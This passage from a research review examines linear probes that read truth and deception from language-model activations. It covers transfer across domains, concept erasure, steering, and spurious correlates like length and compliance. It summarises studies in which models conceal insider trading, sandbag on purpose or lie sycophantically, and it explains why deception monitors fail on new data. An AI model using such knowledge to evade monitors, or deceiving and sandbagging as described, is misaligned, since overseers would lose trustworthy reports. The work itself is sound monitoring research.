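Directions of all these types exist whenever the domains' mean differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. We can then find a weight vector whose inner products with the mean differences take any values we choose, such as 1 for every domain, or 1 for one domain and 0 for the rest. With ten domains and thousands of dimensions, independence is almost certain, so we learn little about the model from the existence of general and specific directions. It is more informative to measure how well each direction separates the classes despite the noise, and to test whether a general direction also works on domains that weren't used to find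 it.

### Five kinds of truth and several kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four kinds, made up of true claims and their false versions. Each of these statements appears as the probed model's reply to "Please tell me a fact", although that model didn't write it. The ethical examples came from an existing benchmark.

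For sycophantic lying, the model first answered a multiple-choice science or mathematics question with no user opinion in the prompt. It then got the same question from a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. The response counted as a lie if the model dropped its first answer to agree with the user, which Llama-3.3-70B did 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest case, the user stated the model's first answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

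The expectation-inverted dataset puts true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement breaks this instruction, so Ying and colleagues count it as the lie. The lies told in pursuit of a goal came from three earlier benchmarks, in which models concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed on a test, or played a role.

### Transfer between the domains

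The table shows how well each logistic probe from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B worked on the other domains. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
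| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | about as high as the best single-domain probe |

Probes transferred well among all five kinds of truth. The definitional and empirical probes had a plain cosine near zero, even though one transferred to the other almost perfectly. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found that the Mahalanobis cosine also predicted transfer better than the plain cosine for directions they built from role-play, though by a smaller margin. It accounted for 67% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 41% for the plain cosine.

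The expectation-inverted probe's AUROC of 0.28 is further from chance than 0.55. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so the probe picks up something related to ordinary truth, with the opposite sign. This is expected because true statements count as lies in its training data. A probe that detected only literal truth would have scored close to 0, so this one probably combined literal truth with other features.

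Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced an extreme version of this reversal. He rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling a secret bit (0 or 1) to an ally and giving a rival the opposite value. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000. The true bit always matches the rewarded answer with allies, so the ally-trained probe could have learned either, but the two are always opposite with rivals. The bit was still readable even though the ally-trained probe ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. However, the prompt states the bit, so the probes trained on both kinds of conversation may just be reading a copy of the input.

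Joint training on expectation-inverted and ordinary statements poses a similar problem. The meaning of the label flips between the two, so a linear score that combines only literal truth and prompt type can't succeed on both. An AUROC of 0.95 on ordinary statements would mean about 0.05 on the inverted ones. The joint probe must therefore use further information, such as whether a statement follows the instruction, or separate signals for truth under the two prompt types. Its success shows that the activations contain such information, but not that literal truth has one direction everywhere.

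### Extracting general directions, then specific ones

To look for both kinds of direction, Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a probe with weights w, removes the part of every activation that lies along w,

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w,

and trains a new probe on what is left. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Their stratified version works from general to specific:

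1. Train probes on all domains together and remove five directions in turn.
2. Repeat with smaller groups, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional statements, to remove what those domains share.
3. Train probes on each domain separately, using only what remains.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading, and the next four also did well across domains. After the removals, most of the directions from the third step did well on their own domain but scored close to chance on the others.

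These results show that the domains share some linearly readable information and that each also has some of its own. They don't show how many features are involved. Removing a probe's weight direction from the activations can leave much of the concept's pattern in place, so several of the general directions could correspond to the same feature.

The specific directions have a different weakness. By the third step, Ying and colleagues had removed 14 directions according to the main text, but 21 or 22 according to the appendix. The information left in a domain may include traces of how Gemini wrote its false claims. A probe that used these traces would succeed on new examples from the same dataset and fail elsewhere, as would a probe that detected a specific kind of truth.

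### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

A second experiment looked for directions that some domains share and others don't. Ying and colleagues used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes the activations as little as possible while making a label impossible to predict linearly. For a yes-or-no label it amounts to

h′ = h − (w·(h − m)) Δμ,

where m is the average activation, Δμ is the mean difference, and w is the Fisher direction scaled so that w·Δμ = 1. The filter w measures how much of the concept is present, and the method subtracts that amount of the pattern. The two classes then have the same average activation.

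In the two-domain example, erasing A changes B's mean difference from (2, −1) to (0.8, −1.6). A probe retrained on B still reaches an AUROC of 0.90, down from 0.94, because the erasure removes the general part but leaves B's specific part.

Ying and colleagues erased one of the five kinds of truth at a time, retrained all the probes and repeated the transfer tests. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while the others still worked almost perfectly on their own domains. Their transfer to other domains still worked well for some pairs but failed completely for others, depending on both the erased domain and the training domain.

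They then fitted a model that assigns a "capacity" to every subset of domains. In this model, a probe transfers from one domain to another to the extent that it relies on subsets containing both. Erasing a third domain removes every subset that includes it. In the best fit, the largest capacities belonged to subsets of three to six domains, rather than to one direction shared by all domains or to directions specific to a single domain.

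The assumption about erasure is too strong. Suppose each domain's mean difference combines a feature shared by all domains with one unique to that domain, so that every pair has the same cosine c. With equal noise in all directions, erasing one domain's direction lowers the cosine between any two others only to c/(1 + c), for example from 0.6 to 0.375. Probes would still transfer between those two domains. Under the capacity model, this would imply a feature that they share with each other but not with the erased domain, although no such feature exists.

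In this example, however, erasure would weaken all the remaining pairs equally. Transfer stayed intact in some cases and failed in others, which is better evidence of partial sharing than the fitted capacities are.

### Partial overlap between kinds of lying

Studies of lying also suggest that deception directions have both shared and specific parts. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares a model's direction for unprompted deception with its direction for instructed deception. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, and both values rose after the researchers removed the direction that distinguishes the unprompted setting from the instructed one.

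In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor gains from specific probes. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B activations, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions in the training prompts, and tested them on ten deception datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe chosen for its average performance | 0.721 |
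| Best deception-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winner by its score on the test dataset. Probes trained on the datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Much of the signal that probes could read in each dataset was therefore specific to that dataset, though some of this specific signal may be unrelated to deception.

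*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) disputes the finding that sycophancy lies far from other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained to detect whether a user's stated answer was wrong were also able to separate true from false factual statements, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. The weight vectors of full probes for the two tasks had a cosine of only about 0.1, but the mean differences had cosines of 0.44 to 0.73, which suggests a good deal of overlap that the weight vectors didn't show.

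The two sets of results concern different cases. In Pandey's data, the label depends only on the user's answer, not on the model's reply. In Ying and colleagues' sycophancy data, every lie is a case where the model gave in to the user, which it did more often when it had been less confident in its first answer. Ying and colleagues also averaged activations over the model's reply, while Pandey used the last token of the prompt. A general signal for "this claim is wrong" could be strong before the model replies and much weaker while it writes a reply that agrees with the user.

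### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues next tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They steered Llama-3.1-8B with each direction at layer 15 on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 1.05 and 0.93 if the logarithms are natural. The changes were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model was already most confident.

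Ying and colleagues conclude that the model encodes general truth directions, but that these may play no part in the mechanism that makes its answers truthful. They suggest that a general direction could be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Probes could read the intended audience's expertise from a model's activations, but steering along that direction had no effect on what the model wrote.

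The steering result doesn't quite fit that pattern, because the general direction did have an effect, slightly larger than that of the specific directions, but it lowered the difference instead of raising it. A sum of specific directions could do this if some of them lowered the difference, and the sycophancy direction lowered it even more than the general one did. The test questions also favoured the specific directions, many of which came from datasets of facts. Ying and colleagues report no comparison with random directions of the same length, so it is hard to say how much of either effect has to do with truth.

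### Base models and chat models

Further training can change how much domains overlap. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models made from them. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B. In the chat version, the AUROC was 0.62, about half as far above the chance level of 0.5. In Llama-8B, it fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

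In two Qwen models, the same drop appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large weights, so the result depends on how researchers train the probe. The weak penalty in the main experiments lets probes rely heavily on dimensions with little variance, which may have hidden the change in Qwen.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Pandey's results make a simple link less likely, because behaviour can evidently change a lot while the overlap between directions stays almost the same. Additional training against sycophancy reduced it by 93% in one model and 46% in another, yet the AUROC for transfer from sycophancy to factual falsehood stayed within 0.05 of its earlier value.

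### Why mixtures of tasks gave a different result

The success of joint training may not contradict Azizian and colleagues' results with mixtures of tasks, because the experiments used different training data and different criteria for what counts as true.

| | Ying and colleagues | Azizian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Mostly statements written for the study, plus lies told by models | The model's own answers to questions |
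| Positive class | True or honest statements | Correct answers |
| Joint training with the target domain | Works well on every domain | Falls slightly short of each task's own probe |
| Joint training without the target domain | Not part of the joint-training test | Falls well short of the target's own probe |

The two studies largely agree where they ran the same kind of test. A single probe can work across many domains if its training data include all of them. Azizian and colleagues' main negative result concerns a domain left out of training, so the success of Ying and colleagues' joint probe is not relevant to it. Ying and colleagues' transfer results among the five kinds of truth are relevant, because training on a single domain was enough there, though it was not enough for sycophantic lying.

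The meaning of the label may explain part of the remaining difference. Poulis and colleagues distinguish research on whether a statement in the input is true from research on whether a model's output is correct. Most of the statements in the five kinds of truth are simple and widely known, so the model can usually distinguish the false ones from the true ones. A wrong answer to a hard question is often an error the model does not detect, and the activations may contain nothing that marks the answer as false. A probe for correctness might then have to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could differ between arithmetic and biology.

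*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. In small language models, a single truth direction fell further behind a full linear probe as the share of facts the model couldn't produce grew. One direction may be nearly enough for facts a model knows, but much less adequate for the rest.

### One feature or a sum of several

A probe that succeeds on every training domain may use a single shared feature or add up separate ones. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as the sum of the seven single-task weight vectors. They took this as a sign that the directions are orthogonal, because they expected overlapping directions to interfere when added. However, the result doesn't distinguish orthogonal directions from shared ones, because only components that point in opposite directions cancel. Adding seven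 copies of the same direction just gives that direction again.

The loss in performance from combining domains can be more informative. Suppose each of K domains has its own feature, and all K features have independent noise of equal size in every domain. In any one domain, a probe that sums the features gets signal from one and noise from all K, so its separation is 1/√K of what the domain's own probe achieves. With seven domains and single-domain AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, the summed probe would reach 0.73 to 0.81. Ying and colleagues' joint probe did about as well as the best single-domain probes, which is evidence against this kind of sum.

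Summing domain-specific features would work much better if each feature varied little outside its own domain. For example, a feature for fictional truth might vary a lot in statements about stories and hardly at all in statements about chemistry. If each feature's standard deviation outside its own domain were 0.2 instead of 1, the summed probe would reach 0.93 to 0.98. We couldn't tell such a sum from one shared feature by joint performance alone.

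Researchers could check this by measuring how much the scores along each domain-specific direction vary in the other domains. If they vary as much there as in their own domain, summing the directions should noticeably reduce performance, so a joint probe that performs almost as well as the domain-specific probes must be using something the domains share. If the scores hardly vary in the other domains, the joint direction could be a combination of specific features that are inactive outside their own domains.

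### Testing on domains left out of training

The most direct test of the two views is to hold out each domain completely and train probes on a growing number of the others. If the domains share a feature, it should become clearer with each added domain, because the domain-specific parts partly cancel. A probe that only sums unrelated features should stay at chance on the held-out domain, however many others it was trained on.

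The next table gives the predictions of a simple model in which every pair of mean differences has the same cosine, the noise is equal in all directions, and each domain's own probe has an AUROC of 0.98. The predictions are for a probe that averages the mean differences from the training domains.

| Cosine between any two domains | 1 training domain | 5 training domains | 40 training domains |
|---|---|---|---|
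| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

With a cosine of 0.3, the probe never matches one trained on the missing domain, since it can't learn the part specific to that domain. The spectrum hypothesis therefore also predicts a shortfall like the one Azizian and colleagues found. The two views differ on whether performance starts above chance and rises with the number of training domains.

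Al Zami and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment with Llama-3.3-70B on six datasets of lies and honest answers. Probes trained on one dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on that dataset and 0.73 on the others. Probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.85 on the sixth. These numbers are close to the row for a cosine of 0.3, although the five-dataset probes also had more training examples. The overlap was uneven, as 6 of the 30 single-dataset transfers were below chance. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, in which the accuracy of probes trained on one dataset fell by about 25% on a new one, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly across tasks.

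Adding data doesn't always help. Al Zami and colleagues also built directions from ten families of role-play questions. The direction built from all the questions averaged 0.88 on five lie-detection datasets, and the one from the best single family averaged 0.91, though they could identify that family only after seeing the results.

A decisive experiment would include simple statements, the model's own answers and its lies, using the same model and layer throughout. Each text would have one label for whether it is true and another for whether it matches the answer the model gives when not under pressure. Researchers could then train a probe on everything except arithmetic answers and test it on those answers as they add training domains. Steady improvement would count against the task-specific view. Improvement only when the training data includes another mathematical task would favour directions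 shared by a few related domains.

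## The case that the shared signal is a correlate of the concept

A probe can transfer between two datasets without detecting the concept if some other property correlates with the label in both. If that correlation reverses, the same probe will rank most negatives above most positives. Experiments on deception, truth and harmful requests show that probes often rely on such correlates. Showing that a correlate explains all of the transfer is harder, and sometimes the correlate may be part of what the label means.

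### A concept cue and a length cue

Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with independent noise of variance 1 within each class. The first coordinate is a cue to the concept, and positives average 1 higher on it in every dataset. The second increases with text length. In the source dataset, positives tend to be longer and average 2 higher on the second coordinate, so the mean difference and the Fisher direction are both (1, 2). The table gives the AUROC of three probes as the link between length and label changes.

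| Dataset | Mean difference | Source probe, (1, 2) | Length only, (0, 1) | Concept only, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, or a target with the same link | (1, 2) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Target with no link | (1, 0) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Target with the link reversed | (1, −2) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

When the link between length and the concept is the same in both datasets, a probe that responds only to length transfers much better than one that responds only to the concept. When the link reverses, the source probe's AUROC falls to 0.17, although the concept cue hasn't changed. Its AUROC drops below 0.5 once negatives average more than 0.5 higher than positives on the length cue, only a quarter of the difference in the source dataset.

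Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed that a probe can detect an object fairly well without any training examples of it. For instance, they trained a probe for horses and collected 50 images without horses that it wrongly classified as containing a horse. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images. Across 148 concepts, the second probes classified images of the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for standard probes, and the directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

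They attribute this to spurious correlations, such as the surroundings in which an object usually appears. But the first probe selected the false positives by their scores, so they would lie further along its direction whatever it detected. Some may be images that happen to score high on a real horse feature. The experiment shows that accuracy can't confirm what a probe detects, but it probably overstates how much of that accuracy comes from correlates.

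Probes may also rely on a correlate because it varies a lot. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, attribute this to the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights. A probe needs a smaller weight on a direction with more variance to change the scores by a given amount. If one cue has a standard deviation of 5 and another has 1, the penalty for using the first is 1/25 as large. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. On the Waterbirds images, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points.

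Whitening doesn't remove a correlate that helps to predict the label. Holstege and colleagues derive the weights for a simple model in which a concept cue and a correlate each have noise with standard deviation σ around their class means. Allowing for scale, the weight on the correlate divided by the weight on the concept cue approaches

ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²),

where ρ is the training correlation between the label and the correlated attribute. If the two agree in 90% of examples, ρ is 0.8. With σ = 0.1, as in their simulation, the ratio is only 0.02. With σ = 1 it would be 0.59, because the concept cue is then so noisy that the correlate adds useful information.

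### Choosing components for a deception probe

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars tested whether a probe fails on new data because the activations lack the relevant information or because training picks a poor direction. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's honest and deceptive replies in role-playing scenarios, then applied it to three other datasets. In two of them, the model acts as a trader who has used insider information. In "Report", it decides whether to disclose this. In "Confirm", it has already hidden this and is asked to confirm that it used no insider information. In the third dataset, "Sandbagging", the model is told to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

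The role-playing probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes trained on each target, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-playing data, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively. So the 100 components contained enough information to detect deception in every target, but the role-playing probe gave them the wrong weights.

To test whether role-playing data could supply better weights, they added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved AUROC on the target. They fitted the probe's weights to role-playing labels and used target labels only to choose the components. On average, the search stopped after 8 components for Confirm, 14 for Sandbagging and 15 for Report.

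| Components used by the role-playing probe | AUROC on Report | AUROC on Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| 14 or 15 components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

Ranking components by their weights in the role-playing probe produced probes that transferred only about as well as the original one. Ranking them by their weights in a target-trained probe worked well on Report but gave an AUROC below 0.5 on Sandbagging. The length example suggests why. When the link reverses, length separates the target classes better than the concept cue does, so a ranking by target weights would put length first. But a probe trained on the source would give length the wrong sign and reach an AUROC of only 0.08. To transfer, a component must predict the label in the same direction in both datasets.

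Yoo and Skapars describe the search results as an upper bound because the search used labels that someone applying the probe to a new domain wouldn't have. They measured AUROC on target examples that the search had not used, which guards against fitting chance patterns in individual examples. But the search still fitted the probe to the target dataset through the choice of components to discard.

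The search might succeed even if the role-playing probe had learned nothing general. Suppose 30 independent components carry equal information about the target label, and the probe gives them weights of equal size but random sign. About 15 would have the right sign by chance. Keeping only those would preserve 71% of the best possible separation, giving an AUROC of about 0.88 when the best probe reaches 0.95, or 0.79 when it reaches 0.87. The observed values are only somewhat higher, at 0.929 and 0.832. Repeating the search with shuffled role-playing labels would show how much of the improvement comes from signs that are right by chance.

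The components chosen by a language model are better evidence of a shared signal, because the model used no target data to choose them. GPT-5-mini read the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest scores on each component, described the contrast and rated how well it would carry over to other kinds of deception. It gave 19 components the highest rating twice, and these closed 78% of the gap to the label-based search on Report and 25% on Sandbagging.

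The shared signal may be a correlate of deception rather than deception itself. According to GPT-5-mini's descriptions, one useful component contrasts denying something with giving details, and another reflects hedging and defensive wording. But honest people also deny things and hedge. A probe that uses these components could work across datasets where liars deny things and honest speakers admit them, but fail when an innocent person truthfully denies an accusation.

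Similar data gave a more extreme result in five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on role-playing, insider trading or sandbagging had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, but only 0.468 when tested on a different dataset. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.16 and 0.27 in all five models. Sampling error is unlikely to reverse the rankings so consistently, but a correlate could if it were linked to the label in opposite ways in the two datasets. The correlate may involve style, since the role-playing replies are free-form and the sandbagging ones are multiple-choice answers.

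Both experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.157 here and 0.606 in Yoo and Skapars's test. The experiment with the lower figure used a layer about a quarter of the way through the network instead of halfway, and replies written by a larger model. The reversal therefore isn't a fixed relation between the two kinds of deception.

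### Truth and compliance

Chat models learn both to tell the truth and to follow instructions, so a probe trained to detect truth may detect compliance instead. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Three models answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once truthfully as a helpful assistant and once falsely as a persona. The researchers counted an answer as false if it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant, even when it matched the persona's beliefs.

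In this form, the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. This makes the true answer less likely and less compliant than the false one, the reverse of what is often found in training data.

They also built a test of compliance with the system prompt. For example, the prompt might require an integer in square brackets when the question is 7 + 6. The answer "(13)" is true but breaks the format, while "[11]" follows the format but is false. Other examples require round brackets, so a probe can't succeed by recognising one type of bracket.

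The table shows AUROCs for four earlier kinds of probe and a new one, all in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data or method | Original prompts | Both answers after persona prompt | Both answers after assistant prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model "Did you lie?" after its answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 0.141 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.170 |
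| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

The forced-opposite questions in the new probe's training data break the link between truth and compliance. For example, the system prompt might say to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The answer "Yes" is labeled "honest" even though it disobeys the system prompt. Adding these questions raised AUROC under the shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.976. The new probe was also trained on an extra topic, chemical symbols, but a version without that topic did equally well.

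The perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because the training data contain the same kind of conflict. The two columns with shared prompts are more convincing evidence that the new probe doesn't rely heavily on compliance. The true answer is the compliant one under the assistant prompt but not under the persona prompt, so a probe that relied heavily on compliance would do much better under one prompt than the other. The new probe's AUROCs were 0.978 and 0.976.

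The assistant prompt also rules out the possibility that the earlier failures came from inserting answers the model wouldn't normally have written after a different prompt. The false answers were equally out of place after the assistant prompt, yet the "Did you lie?" probe rose to 0.991.

Compliance doesn't explain all the failures under personas. The probe trained on paired replies scored lowest of the four on the compliance test, at 0.032, but kept an AUROC of 0.901 under the shared persona prompt. Following a formatting rule and playing a persona may involve different signals. The correlates a probe picks up also depend on the model. With the same kind of training data, the paired-reply probe scored 0.989 on the compliance test in Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 in Gemma 4 31B.

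### When a correlate belongs to the concept

Objecting that a probe tracks a correlate assumes that the correlate is separate from the concept, which isn't always clear. Yao and colleagues used passage length as a proxy for extended argument, and a writer needs space to develop an argument around a series of questions. A probe that scores long passages higher may therefore be responding to the length that normally comes with one kind of rhetorical question.

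Holstege and colleagues' results on MultiNLI, which they tested along with Waterbirds, raise a similar issue. In MultiNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and researchers often treat negation words as a spurious cue. Whitening did not significantly improve accuracy on the worst group, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that a classifier might need the negation words. For example, "No dog is barking" contradicts "A dog is barking" because of the word "no".

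In lie detection, whether the shared signal is the concept or only a correlate depends on what the probe is meant to detect. A flat-earther persona who denies that the Earth is round says something false without necessarily meaning to deceive. Whether the speaker believes the claim matters for detecting intentional deception, but a monitor for false information should ignore it.

Editing the texts would help separate length from argument in the rhetorical-question data. One could pad a passage with irrelevant sentences, or condense its argument without changing the question. If padding alone raised the probe's score as much as a longer argument did, the probe would be responding to length. If condensing the argument left the score almost unchanged, length would matter much less.

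A simpler test, possible with the existing data, is to compute AUROC using only positive–negative pairs of similar length. In the example with two cues, exact matching on the length cue would give the source probe an AUROC of 0.76 and the length-only probe 0.50. Another test is to measure rank agreement between the transferred and in-domain probes separately for short, medium and long passages. If the two probes' rank correlation of about 0.5 came mainly from length, it should fall sharply within each group.

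If both AUROC and rank agreement stayed about the same, length could not be the main signal the probes share. A fall in either would not prove that length is irrelevant to the concept, because long passages may also contain more argument.

### Controls for correlates

A text-only baseline measures how well a classifier can predict the label without the model's activations. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained one on word counts, giving more weight to rare words. It detected sycophantic replies with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probes.

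A test of transfer should expose the baseline to the same shift as the probe. Tsatsos trained probes and a text classifier on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. The probes beat the classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on held-out XSTest prompts and by 0.03 to 0.20 on prompts from other sources. Lee and Kondor found a clearer advantage for sentiment, where a probe transferred between models reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for a text classifier. Their text classifier for toxicity reached 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a baseline with too few labels can make a probe look better than it is.

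A probe that only matches the word-count baseline may still use different information from the baseline. One that beats it may use a correlate that word counts miss, such as compliance, which depends on how an answer relates to an instruction.

Matched pairs test whether a probe relies on a correlate by holding the correlate fixed while the concept changes. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced the harmful part of malicious prompts but kept their form, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these altered prompts as harmless. Paraphrasing the altered prompts from two of the datasets raised accuracy to between 83% and 100%, so the original phrasing had caused many of the false alarms.

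However, these accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether each harmful prompt still scored above its harmless version, which would be the most direct test of ranking. Another result from Wang and colleagues does suggest that ranking failed. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained on one set of harmful questions flagged 0.4% of the harmful prompts in another set, AdvBench, but 5.4% of ordinary harmless instructions.

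When researchers can't write close pairs, they can vary the concept and the correlate independently. For example, a probe for evaluation awareness should distinguish tests from normal use. Standard training data use benchmark questions for tests and chat messages for normal use, so purpose and format change together. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses all four combinations of purpose and format, including real user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Devbunova found that standard probes mainly tracked format, while training on pairs that broke the link between format and purpose recovered a real signal of context.

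Labels can also introduce correlates. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studied scores that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Some automatic measures of correctness favour short answers, and some uncertainty scores rise with length. When such measures supplied the labels, answer length alone was a competitive predictor, but it ranked last when a language model judged correctness. Azizian and colleagues used a language-model judge for their correctness probes, so this bias is less likely to explain their results.

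Datasets with a reversed correlate give the strictest test, because the AUROC of a probe that relies mainly on the correlate should fall below 0.5 instead of just decreasing. But they only test correlates that researchers have thought of. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' reversal tests, which covered compliance, the likelihood of the answer and a persona's private belief. When both answers followed the same persona prompt, its AUROC was 0.171, and the researchers suspect another, unidentified correlate.
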